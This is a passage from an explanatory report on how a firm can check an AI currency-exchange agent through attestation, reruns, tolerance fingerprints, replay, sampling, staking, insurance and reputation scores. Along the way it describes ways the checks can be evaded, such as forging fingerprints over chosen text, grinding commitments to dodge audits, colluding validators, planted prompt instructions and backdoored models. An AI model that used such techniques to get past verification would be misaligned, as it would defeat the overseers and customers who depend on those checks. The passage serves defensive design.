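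Hardware makers respond to firmware flaws by releasing an update and revoking the old version, after which reports from machines that haven't updated fail the check. Imamura points out that revocation also cancels stored audit certificates from the old version, so the operator has to run those audits again. The firm should check the maker's current revocation list on the day it pays, even if an audit certificate passed last month.

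### When to verify the machine's location and owner

An attestation identifies the chip's maker but not where the chip is or who can open the case. Allen and colleagues conclude that TEEs are suitable only when the parties can make some assumption about the hardware's operator. If the currency agent's operator keeps the server in its own office, the firm would be assuming that the operator won't attack its own machine.

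Imamura recommends that the TEEs that build and audit code be hosted by a party with no reason to cheat either side, because an operator could otherwise forge a clean audit result for itself. Imamura suggests large cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centres. The same recommendation applies equally to the TEE that runs the agent.

The firm needs a statement signed by the cloud company that the chip with this identifier is in its data centre. The operator's word that it uses a cloud company isn't enough, since an operator who forged a report would make the same claim. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have something close to this built in, because Amazon signs the attestation itself. But they also rely on Amazon's software to keep the agent isolated, so the firm has to trust Amazon with that isolation as well as with the physical security of its data centre.

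How much this matters depends on what the operator could gain by breaking the TEE. If the attestation only shows that the audited model is running, a cheating operator might keep $400 per order of this size. Equipment costing $1,000 would pay for itself after three orders, although the attack also takes skill. Few operators would bother for one customer, but a stolen key works against every customer, and the firm can't see how many the operator has. The firm should ask for proof of location if it plans to use the agent regularly.

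If the TEE holds the keys to the account that receives the firm's dollars, the operator could take the full $40,000 by breaking it once. The firm should therefore not pay until the cloud company confirms where the machine is. It can skip this check if a smart contract holds the dollars until the agreed number of euros arrives, because breaking the TEE would no longer give the operator access to the money.

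## Re-running the agent's work

The firm can also ask a third party, called a validator, to run the currency agent's model again and check whether it gives the same answer. This is called re-execution. It can work without trusted hardware, and the validator can run the ordinary model instead of the whole-number version that Sable and FlashProve need. But the validator must have the same model, the exact input and the settings. Anyone with suitable hardware can re-run an open model, while re-running a rented one depends on the provider still offering the same version.

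The computing costs very little. Solberg's figures for Sable imply that a plain rerun of a 4,096-token request would cost about 0.15 cents.

A matching rerun, like a proof of inference, shows which model gave the answer but not whether the answer was right. To look for a misread decimal or a planted instruction, the firm should rerun the order with different random choices or on a different model and see whether the amount or account number changes.

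### Why an honest rerun can differ

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually picks one of the likely tokens at random. Two runs of the same agent can therefore choose different venues even if nobody tampered with either run. Using the same seed for both runs addresses this. A seed is a starting number from which a program always generates the same series of random-looking numbers.

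Suppose the model scores venue A at 5.0 and venue B at 4.2. Common software uses a seed to generate a random amount for each score, adds it, and picks the higher total. If the random amounts are 0.1 for A and 1.2 for B, the totals are 5.1 and 5.4, and the software picks B. A validator with the same seed gets the same random amounts. As with Sable, the firm should supply the seed, so that the operator can't try different seeds until one gives the result it wants.

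Rounding causes the remaining differences. A computer that keeps only four digits would round 1,000 + 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would change nothing. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and the total would round to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server is handling at once.

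These tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply may then diverge completely, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always took the highest-scoring token. A validator that required identical text would have repeatedly accused an honest operator. *Hawkeye* (2026) makes the same point about bit-by-bit comparison.

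### Making the rerun match exactly

Much of this apparent randomness disappears if the operator keeps better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified standard inference software. The results matched to the last bit whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together) were the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only true randomness came from a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

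Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the operator needs to log only one extra number, the batch size, for each step of the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so the validator might not need the same chip.

The alternative is to make every run add numbers in the same order. In *EigenAI* (2026), Alves, Stephens and colleagues describe their company's service, which does this on one type of GPU. All 10,000 test runs matched exactly on H100s, and the custom routines for matrix multiplication ran at 95 to 98 percent of normal speed. No outputs matched between an H100 and an older A100. Cankaya says earlier routines that give the same result at any batch size reduce throughput by about 20 percent, although the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report very little overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens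 at full speed, checks them in a fixed order and goes back when it finds a mismatch.

Exact matching suits payments best because its result can't be disputed. If one bit differs, the model, the input or the operator's record of the conditions is wrong.

### Comparing within a tolerance

Many operators use mixed hardware and won't keep such records. The validator then has to decide how much difference is innocent.

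*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a reply against a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. Once every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, because rounding disturbs large values least, and encodes them in 258 bytes. The validator feeds the whole reply through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares its own 128 values with the fingerprint. It rejects the reply if more than 38 of them differ in scale, or if the finer digits differ too much on average.

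TOPLOC made no errors in its tests, which covered different models, altered prompts and a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed the scale of at least 67 of the 128 values. An instruction to prefer the operator's own trading venue might be detected in the same way if the validator reruns the order with the audited prompt. But Ong and colleagues chose their limits after studying errors from the same experiments, so the perfect score somewhat overstates TOPLOC's reliability. Some of the tests used 400 prompts, and by the formula for clean audit tests, 400 successes are still consistent with an error rate of about 0.7 percent.

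Karvonen and colleagues developed two successors, Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR. Token-DiFR needs only the text and the seed. In the example above, the validator's totals are 5.1 for venue A and 5.4 for venue B, so if the operator reports A, the gap is 0.3. An honest operator produces a few small gaps through rounding, while one who uses a cheaper model produces more and larger gaps. Activation-DiFR compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, but usually needs less data for the same accuracy.

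*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures how much results differ across four types of GPU, then sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model.

| Method | Best reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | No false alarms or misses in its own tests | Has trouble recognising 8-bit numbers and small changes to the prompt |
| Token-DiFR | Almost perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | Needs 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for subtler savings, and mixed hardware can hide the smallest changes |
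| Activation-DiFR | Almost perfect detection of 4-bit weights from 2 tokens | Doesn't show that the model chose the text |
| TAO | No false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, and no successful attacks under its measured tolerances | Needs an honest majority on the committee that applies those tolerances |

"Almost perfect" here means a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, with false alarms limited to 1 percent. Using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones is a common way to save money, so these results are directly relevant to the firm's worry about substitution.

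An operator could fake a payment instruction even if the validator checks fingerprints of the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues note that the operator could write any text it liked, run the correct model over that text and submit a perfect fingerprint. The operator of the currency agent could type "use venue B" itself and pass. Token-DiFR is harder to fool, because the validator can see that the model wouldn't have chosen those words with that seed. But it normally averages the gaps over many tokens, which could hide one altered digit in an account number. Over 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs, so an honest reply of 300 tokens might still contain up to six mismatches. The validator should therefore check each token of the payment instruction separately and treat a large gap there as a failure.

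When few jobs are dishonest, even a 1 percent false alarm rate can make most accusations wrong. Suppose a validator checks 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are dishonest, and catches all 10. It will also flag about 100 honest jobs, so only about one accusation in eleven is correct. Under a tolerance scheme, a mismatch should therefore lead to a second, stricter check before anybody loses a deposit.

### Replay from a signed record

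An operator could defeat any rerun by giving the validator a false input. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a record that prevents this. The sender and receiver of each message sign an entry that contains hashes of the input and output, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one. The agent's certificate names its model and states how closely a rerun should match. A verifier later obtains the original input, checks it against the sender's signature, runs the named model with the recorded seed and compares the two outputs. If the firm signed its order, the currency agent's operator can't substitute a different one later.

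More clean replays give more assurance, as with audit tests, though Zhou uses 99 percent confidence instead of 95. If an agent passes 50 independent replays, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 9 percent. Passing 200 lowers it to 2.3 percent, and 500 to 0.9 percent. The bound covers only jobs like those in the sample, so an operator that behaves honestly until a $40,000 order arrives can pass all 500 replays.

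Zhou tested nine models from seven providers through their ordinary APIs, with random sampling turned off. The main measure was the share of positions at which two replies had the same character. Reruns of the same model averaged 0.538, while replies from different models averaged 0.114. Scores for reruns ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. One extra word at the start of a reply shifts everything after it, so two replies that mean the same thing can score low.

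The scores overlap too much for a single replay to show reliably whether a model has been substituted. At the best cut-off that Zhou found, 0.146, the reported accuracy implies that the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43 percent. Zhou also suggests a pass mark of 0.10 for prose, which is below the average score for two different models. But with ten prompts, the method detected about 99 percent of the models that Zhou had retrained to contain a backdoor, because the retraining had also changed their ordinary replies.

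For a payment, the verifier should extract the payee, amount and rate from both replies and require them to be identical. Text similarity is the wrong measure because if the operator changes one digit of the account number in a 1,000-character reply, the score is still 0.999.

Zhou's zero-knowledge variant lets an agent show that two replies match without revealing either. The proof takes 0.17 seconds for 1,000 characters and 0.75 seconds for 4,000. It is fast because it covers only the comparison, so the verifier still has to trust that whoever produced the second reply ran the right model. Zhou contrasts this with BAID, a system that proves the model's whole computation and takes about 120 seconds per interaction.

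Like attestation, replay has to cover every agent in a chain. Zhou proves that if one agent can't be replayed, everything after it is left unverified, however carefully the later agents keep their records.

### How many jobs to check

A validator that can't rerun everything may pick jobs at random. If it checks a share *c* of all jobs and never misses a dishonest one, an agent that cheats on *k* jobs is caught with probability

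1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

Checking 5 percent of jobs catches an agent that cheats once only 5 percent of the time. The probability of catching it rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, if it cheats 20 times, and reaches 95 percent if it cheats 59 times.

Random checks therefore work against habitual substitution. An operator that keeps $400 from every order would cheat 20 times on average before a check found it, taking $8,000. Random checks do very little against one-time theft, since an operator that steals $40,000 and disappears has a 95 percent chance of avoiding the check. No sampling rate much below 100 percent solves this, because there is only one chance to select the job for checking. Rerunning an order costs a fraction of a cent in computing, so the firm should have every large order rerun and sample only the small ones.

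Checking only a sample of a job's parts weakens the check further. In its test on a 70-billion-parameter model, *Seal, Then Sample* proved three randomly chosen parts out of 161, plus the two at the ends. A single false part in the middle had a 1.9 percent chance of being selected. An even chance of finding the same fault would require 37 separate audits, and a 95 percent chance would require 160. A validator that audited 5 percent of jobs this way would find a single false part less than once in a thousand times.

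As in Freivalds' test, the operator must commit to its work before anybody draws the sample. Taking the sample from a hash of that commitment isn't enough here, because the operator can alter the commitment until the draw misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, and an operator with one false part would need only two attempts on average even if the sample covered half of the parts. The firm or a public source should supply the random number for the draw after the operator has committed, and the operator should get only one commitment per order.

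### Results that stand unless challenged

Optimistic verification avoids routine checking altogether. The system accepts a result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. In TAO, it works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, the list of operations and the tolerance for each operation.
2. The operator runs the job, puts down a deposit and posts a commitment to the input and output.
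3. Anyone may rerun the job during the challenge period. If nobody objects, the result becomes final and the operator gets paid.
4. If somebody objects, the operator splits the computation into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger names the first part whose output is outside the tolerance, and the two sides then split that part in the same way.
5. When a single operation is left, a referee checks only that operation. The loser of the dispute forfeits money.

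Yao and colleagues tested halving on models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations. Thirteen halvings are enough for 8,192 operations, and their disputes took 11 to 13 steps. Splitting into 12 parts each time cut this to about three steps. A challenger needed 0.39 to 1.24 times the computing of one ordinary run, and undisputed jobs were only 0.3 percent slower than normal. In their language-model test, though, the model predicted a single token, and a real reply contains hundreds.

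The referee can check the last operation against the largest rounding error that is mathematically possible, without trusting anyone. But these limits are loose enough that up to 2.4 percent of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model changed the chosen token without exceeding them. A committee that reran the operation under the measured tolerances would have stopped every attack.

Honest reruns match exactly in EigenAI, so a committee can rerun the whole job and vote on whether the output is the same, without first narrowing the dispute. Customers' requests stay encrypted until a dispute, when each committee member rebuilds the decryption key inside a TEE. The physical attacks of 2025 therefore threaten EigenAI too, because anyone who extracted that key could read other customers' requests.

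The challenge period protects the firm only if the money doesn't move until the period ends. A one-hour period therefore delays the supplier's euros by at least an hour. A shorter period reduces this delay but leaves a validator less time to fetch the records, rerun the job and object.

### Lazy and colluding validators

Validators earn little from checking when most operators are honest. Suppose a check costs a validator 10 cents in computing and staff time, one job in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a successful challenge earns $500. The average reward is 5 cents per check, so a sensible validator stops checking. Fraud then becomes safer and more common until checking is profitable again. A system that relies on rewards alone will probably settle at some level of undetected fraud.

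Yao and colleagues add random audits, which users pay for through their fees. In their example, the combined rate of audits and voluntary challenges is about 5 percent, which brings back the earlier problem with a single large theft. Such a system deters the operator through the size of the penalty, which depends on the stake.

If the operator has already published its answer, a paid validator can vote that its own rerun matched without running anything. To catch this, the firm could ask each validator for a fingerprint of the model's internal values, while the operator keeps its own fingerprint secret until the validators have answered. The firm could also occasionally include a job with a known error. Each validator can first submit a hash of its answer combined with a random number and reveal both later, which stops validators from copying one another. Xia and colleagues list ERC-8033,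 a proposed Ethereum standard that uses this commit-and-reveal method for councils of agents.

Collusion is harder to prevent. If a tenth of all validators are corrupt, a committee of three drawn at random has a corrupt majority about 2.8 percent of the time. If the operator picks the committee, as ERC-8004's validation registry allows, the operator could guarantee a corrupt majority. Alves and colleagues write that one honest rerun is enough to detect fraud in EigenAI, but the verdict depends on the committee's votes. A result stands only if two thirds of the committee confirm it, so a corrupt group with just over a third of the votes could also take an honest operator's deposit.

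### Work that nobody can repeat

A validator can rerun the model's decision but not the trade that followed, because by then the exchange rate and the web pages the agent read have changed and the money has been sent. The validator must use saved copies of everything the agent read, with web proofs or signatures to show that the copies are genuine. It must also give the model the recorded replies from its tools instead of calling the tools again, because a new call might send a second payment.

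Alves and colleagues say that verifiable inference is most valuable when an agent's output triggers an irreversible action, which is true when the check comes before the action. A challenge that succeeds an hour after the currency agent has sent the euros to a stranger can cost the operator its deposit, but it doesn't recover the euros.

The firm should therefore ask the currency agent to separate the decision from the payment. The agent would first commit to a venue, a rate and a receiving account, and hand over its inputs. A validator chosen by the firm would rerun the decision with the firm's seed, and ordinary code would compare the three fields. The firm would send the dollars only if all three matched. The quoted rate has to stay valid during this check, which should take seconds or minutes. If the currency agent still requires the dollars first, a rerun can only provide evidence for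 a dispute, as with a proof.

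## Setting a stake the agent can lose

The operator deposits money in advance as a stake. If a validator discovers a wrong payment too late to stop it, the operator can still lose some or all of that stake. This penalty is called slashing.

A stake is only as good as its terms. The firm needs to know who deposits the money, who holds it, what counts as a breach, who decides, and who receives what the operator loses. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a standard that settles these points for every job. Three of the seven work for the agent companies t54.ai and Virtuals. Their running example is a small currency exchange, in which a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

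1. The user and the currency agent sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline, a $2 fee and the test of success.
2. The user puts the fee in escrow, which means that a third party or a smart contract holds it until the agreed conditions are met.
3. An underwriter, who takes on the risk of loss for a price, asks the user for a $0.20 premium and the currency agent for $1 of collateral. The collateral is the stake, and a separate vault holds it.
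4. Once both have paid, the vault software releases the $10. If a software assistant acts for the user, it can't approve the release alone. The user or the underwriter must also sign.
5. The currency agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement.
6. If the job passes, the currency agent gets its fee and its collateral back. If it fails in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and can claim the loss from the underwriter, and the currency agent may lose its collateral.

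A breach has to be something an outsider can establish, such as "less than 35,640 euros reached the account named in the signed offer by 17:00", rather than "the agent acted in bad faith".

Schemes differ most on who gets the slashed money. Hu and Rong would send it to the people harmed or to validators. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, puts it in a common treasury that also funds insurance. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* describes burning (destroying) it. Paying the victim gives customers a reason to make false claims, and paying validators gives them a reason to rule against the agent. Burning avoids both problems but leaves the firm $40,000 short. The firm should look for rules that compensate it up to its proven loss.

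### How large the stake must be

Suppose the operator cares only about money and can gain *G* by cheating. Let *p* be the probability that somebody detects the cheating and proves it in time to take the stake *S*. The random checks described in the previous section give one estimate of *p*.

If the operator keeps the gain even when caught, it receives *G* for certain and loses *S* with probability *p*. Its expected profit is *G* − *pS*, so cheating doesn't pay if

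*S* ≥ *G*/*p*

If the adjudicator can also recover the gain, the operator keeps *G* only when nobody catches it. Its expected profit is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*, so cheating doesn't pay if

*S* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Recovering the gain lowers the required stake by exactly *G*. For a theft of $40,000, the minimum stakes are:

| Probability of detection and proof | Operator keeps the gain | Adjudicator recovers the gain |
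|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $800,000 | $760,000 |
| 20 percent | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| 80 percent | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 99 percent | $40,404 | $404 |

Better detection can therefore reduce the capital the operator must put up. Raising *p* from 20 to 80 percent frees $150,000, which would earn the operator $15,000 a year if it could be invested elsewhere at 10 percent. Rerunning the orders costs almost nothing by comparison.

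The value of *p* depends on the kind of cheating. The firm will notice missing euros the same day, so *p* for theft is high if the adjudicator accepts a bank statement as proof. Substituting a cheaper model is much harder to notice, but it gains the operator only $400. A stake of $8,000 deters it even if validators check just 5 percent of orders.

*AgentCity* adds one more term, the share of the stake that the rules let an adjudicator take. If that share is half, the operator has to deposit twice as much.

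By this measure, the $1 of collateral in the example from Hua and colleagues wouldn't deter anyone from stealing $10. Even if detection were certain, the stake would have to be at least $10 to deter a thief who keeps the money. The underwriter covers the other $9 of a loss, so a $0.20 premium is enough only if fewer than about one job in 45 fails. Collateral of this size splits the cost of ordinary failures, but the underwriter needs another way to keep thieves out.

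### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the stake backs one deal at a time. Suppose the operator deposits $200,000, accepts twenty orders of $40,000 at once and steals the full amount. It gains $800,000 and can lose the stake only once, so it comes out $600,000 ahead even if detection is certain. Each customer would get $10,000 if the stake were split equally.

EigenLayer, which lets money staked on Ethereum back other services as well, has to deal with overlapping penalties of this kind. Sigma Prime gives the example of a 32 ETH deposit that loses half to a service and then 16 ETH to Ethereum itself, which leaves 8 ETH rather than nothing because the two penalties overlap. EigenLayer's operators can tie stake to a single service, according to Cryptonewz (2025), but one service may have thousands of customers. So the firm needs a stake that is reserved for its own order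 and that the operator can't withdraw until the challenge period ends.

The formula also assumes that the cheat wants a profit and owns the stake. Hu and Rong point out that stakes work poorly against attackers willing to lose money to do damage, such as a rival that wants the firm's supplier to go unpaid. An outsider who plants an instruction in a web page has even less to fear, because if the attack succeeds, the outsider gets $40,000 and the operator loses the stake. In that case the stake only gives the operator a reason to build better defences.

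A stake deters the operator but not necessarily the model, which has no money to lose and whose weights don't change when the stake is slashed. *AgentCity* therefore directs its penalties at the agent's human owner. Hu and Rong hope that repeated penalties will lead to safer prompts and more self-checks, but the operator has to make those changes.

A stake held in a volatile token can shrink below the minimum. If $50,000 worth of tokens falls by 40 percent to $30,000, stealing $40,000 with an 80 percent chance of detection has an expected profit of $16,000. The operator's own token would be the worst choice, since its price would probably collapse when news of the theft got out. A deposit in dollars, or in a token tied to the dollar, mostly avoids this.

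Heavy penalties also fall on honest operators that make mistakes. If an agent fails on 1 percent of conversions and loses $50,000 each time, the penalties average $500 per conversion, more than a 1 percent fee would bring in. A validator that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest jobs would do the same harm. Honest operators would then raise their prices or leave. Punishing only deliberate fraud would spare them, but it would leave carelessness unpunished and require proof of intent.

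Ethereum penalises the validators that maintain its ledger more heavily when many are at fault around the same time. As eth2book's *Part 2* explains, a validator pays a modest penalty at first, then another eighteen days later, based on how much stake Ethereum slashed in the 18 days before and after the validator's own offence. The total penalty is therefore small for an isolated fault but can take the whole stake in a mass attack. This scheme would suit agents less well, because the theft of one $40,000 payment is also an isolated fault and would draw only a small penalty.

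Adjudicators can be wrong or corrupt. *AgentCity* makes its adjudicators put up stakes that together equal the value of the job. It calculates that bribing enough of them would cost 67 to 80 percent of that value and concludes that bribery would be irrational. That holds only if the operator can steal less than the bribe costs. With seven adjudicators and a $40,000 job, five votes would cost about $28,600, so an operator that had stolen the full amount would keep about $11,400.

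A larger stake makes bribery more tempting. An operator who could lose $200,000 would pay up to that amount in bribes to avoid a conviction, so the adjudicators' stakes have to grow with the operator's.

A bigger stake does not always make honesty more attractive. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning from its good name or cheat once and start again under a new identity. Staking raises the penalty for cheating, but it also raises the cost of honest business. If $200,000 could earn 10 percent elsewhere, locking it up costs $20,000 a year. An operator that makes $15,000 a year from honest conversions before this cost would lose $5,000 a year by staying honest, so a single theft and a quick exit would be more tempting than before.

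### Staking systems in operation

People have staked large sums, but little of the evidence concerns AI agents. Coinpaprika's *EigenLayer restaking* reports that EigenLayer held over $18 billion in February 2026 and that slashing began in April 2025. EigenCloud, EigenLayer's own source, confirms that slashing is live and says that operators choose which services' conditions to accept. The $18 billion covers every use of the system, so it doesn't show how much backs any AI agent.

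EigenAI, the exact-rerun service described earlier, is the closest of these systems to what the firm needs. According to Bankless, its rules call for slashing when a rerun doesn't match, but that doesn't show that anyone has lost money under them.

The clearest cases of actual slashing involve blockchain validators. On 10 September 2025, Ethereum penalised 40 validators for signing conflicting votes. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, one lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300, and the total could exceed $52,000 if the others lost similar amounts. Most of the validators were linked to one company, Ankr, and CryptoSlate treats the event as an operational failure, not an attack. Helius reported that no validator had ever been slashed on Solana, another large blockchain. The network relied on its participants to agree on a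 penalty and restart the ledger.

Conflicting votes are unusually easy to judge because two signatures from the same key prove the offence. Nothing comparable proves that an agent chose a poor exchange rate on purpose. The Ethereum cases therefore show that automatic slashing works for breaches as easy to prove as conflicting votes, and that it also catches people who make mistakes. They don't show whether stakes deter dishonest agent operators.

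If the currency agent advertises a stake, the firm can check much of the claim on the ledger. It should look up the amount, the earliest withdrawal date, any other obligations the stake backs, and who can slash it.

### Escrow, liability and insurance

| Protection | What the firm gets if the euros never arrive | Whose money is tied up | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Compensation, if the rules send it to the victim | The operator's, until the time for challenges has passed | Somebody must prove the breach, and other deals may share the deposit |
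| Escrow | Its own dollars back | The firm's and the operator's, until delivery | It fails if the agent must have the dollars first |
| Legal liability | A claim against the operator | Nobody's | The operator may be out of reach or insolvent |
| Insurance | A payment up to the policy's limit | The insurer's | The policy may exclude the cause of the loss |

ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in February 2026, provides escrow for agents' jobs. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, the client deposits the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund the money. Hua and colleagues consider escrow enough when the client risks only a fee. It isn't enough when the agent must receive the client's capital before anyone can verify the result, which is what the currency agent asks for.

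The firm should question that demand before negotiating a stake. An operator with its own euros could deliver them first and then collect the dollars from escrow. This would tie up $40,000 worth of euros for perhaps an hour, less than the $50,000 stake in the table, and the operator couldn't steal the dollars. An operator that can't afford this probably can't afford an adequate stake either.

Legal liability can put far more at risk than a deposit, because a court can reach a company's other assets. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue that recourse depends largely on the means of payment. A payment through Stripe comes with identity checks and an accountable party, whereas one from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet may leave nobody to sue. Fisher runs Integra Ledger and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association,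 so both have an interest in formal agreements and arbitration. But they are right that two agents that simply exchange money leave no record of which law applies or who settles a dispute, so the signed offer should state both.

Even a good claim of this size may be worth little. If pursuing it costs $15,000 and the firm has an even chance of recovering the full $40,000, the claim is worth $5,000 on average. The model's provider is unlikely to compensate the firm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that providers often disclaim liability for consequential damage.

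### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have begun to end it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Its definition of generative AI covers any system that learned from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). A treasury agent built on a language model fits that definition.

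*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms. Approval lets an insurer use a form but doesn't show that it has. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

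These exclusions may matter less to the firm than they seem to. General liability policies cover bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as those in advertising, so a missing $40,000 probably wasn't covered even before the exclusions. Jones Day (2026) lists cyber and technology policies among those that may still cover some AI losses. But *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* points out that cyber and software cover is designed mainly for breaches, outages and professional errors, not for an agent that takes a wrong action by itself.

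Specialist cover is starting to fill this gap. Trout and colleagues found standalone AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, but describe them as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Trout works for AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and AIUC has a commercial interest in this market. Cowbell will offer a policy to smaller US businesses from 1 January 2027, too late for this week's conversion. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy may cover unrecovered funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures.

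Such a policy would fit the case where a planted instruction makes the firm's own treasury agent pay a stranger. It's less clear that it would cover a payment within the mandate to a currency agent whose operator then steals the money, because the firm's agent would have worked as intended. The firm should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers the second case.

A defect in the model itself could cause claims from thousands of customers at once, because three companies supply over 80 percent of the models that businesses use. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations (confident but false output). They concede that without good logs it's often impossible to tell such a failure from a mistake in how the operator set up the agent. If the currency agent misreads a decimal, its operator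 and the insurer could argue for months over the cause. Signed records of the prompt, the input and the model version would help settle the claim.

### Who can afford to stake

Large stakes favour companies with more capital. To take ten $40,000 orders at once with a 20 percent chance of detection, an operator would have to lock up $2 million. A bank could do this easily, but a small firm with a better agent might not. Hu and Rong warn that high requirements could concentrate the market among rich operators. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists two related problems as unsolved: how to set the penalty, and how to show that every type of agent can still take part profitably.

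Hu and Rong suggest small bonds for minor tasks and larger ones as the possible harm grows. This helps newcomers get started but doesn't make a $40,000 order any cheaper to back. *Agency Protocol* (Joseph, 2025) would reduce the deposit for agents with a proven record. That makes it easier for honest small firms to take part, but an operator that behaves well until a large order arrives would also have less to lose.

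Better detection is a safer way to help small operators. At an 80 percent detection rate, the stake for ten orders falls from $2 million to $500,000, or to $100,000 if the adjudicator can recover the gains. An underwriter could also guarantee the operator's performance for a fee if it had some other reason to trust the operator.

The firm can reduce the required stake further by sending less money at a time. If it sends $2,000 and waits for the euros before sending more, the operator can steal only $2,000, so a stake of $2,500 is enough with an 80 percent chance of detection. The conversion would then take twenty rounds, and the firm would pay fees on each and face some risk that the exchange rate moves before the last one.

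## Building a reputation score that updates continuously

Paying in instalments would also give the firm its own record of the agent, because it would see after each $2,000 whether the euros arrived. Before a first deal, the firm can rely only on other customers' experience. A reputation score is a number computed from an agent's record and updated as new evidence arrives. Suppose the currency agent's profile lists 50 past conversions, 48 of which went well. The value of that record depends on what counted as going well, who reported it and how the score combines the reports.

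### What counts as an outcome and who reports it

As with a stake, the score can test whether the agreed number of euros reached the named account by the deadline. It should also cover the exchange rate. Otherwise an operator that switches to a cheaper model and delivers one percent less will still have a perfect record.

The evidence for a reputation score should come from a source other than the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that in agent benchmarks, a run that makes up a plausible value scores the same as one that computes it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) changes an agent's score only after an outside party has judged the outcome. Payment outcomes are easy to judge, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that open-ended research is much harder to verify, so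 a good score for research rests on weaker evidence.

Only customers who have paid the agent should be able to rate it, but even honest customers may not leave a rating. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) warns that many people don't bother to give feedback and that negative feedback is hard to obtain. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of its orders. If every satisfied customer leaves a rating but only a third of the dissatisfied ones do, its recorded success rate will be 96 percent. A payment system can avoid this by recording the result of every order automatically.

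Popularity is a poor substitute for outcomes in a reputation score. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The ratings barely correlated with upvotes or with karma, the platform's own score. Median karma was 117 for agents with low ratings and 116 for those with high ratings.

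### The beta reputation method

Jøsang and Ismail's method needs only two counts, *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones. The estimated chance that the next outcome will be good is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

For the currency agent this is 49/52, or about 94 percent. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Updating that assumption with the evidence produces a beta distribution, which gives the method its name, and the estimate is the mean of that distribution. A new agent's estimate starts at 50 percent, and one success raises it to 67 percent instead of 100.

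An outcome can also be partly good. If the euros arrive in full but a day late, the customer might report 0.5 good and 0.5 bad.

Jøsang and Ismail also let large transactions count for more, which can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the 48 successes were $10 orders and the two failures were $40,000 orders. If a $40,000 order counts as 1 and smaller orders count in proportion, the successes add up to 0.012, and the estimate falls from 94 to 25 percent.

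Even at 94 percent, the expected loss would be about $2,300 per conversion if every bad outcome lost the whole $40,000. An audit with 300 clean tests supports an upper bound of about $400 on that loss.

### Whose reports count for more

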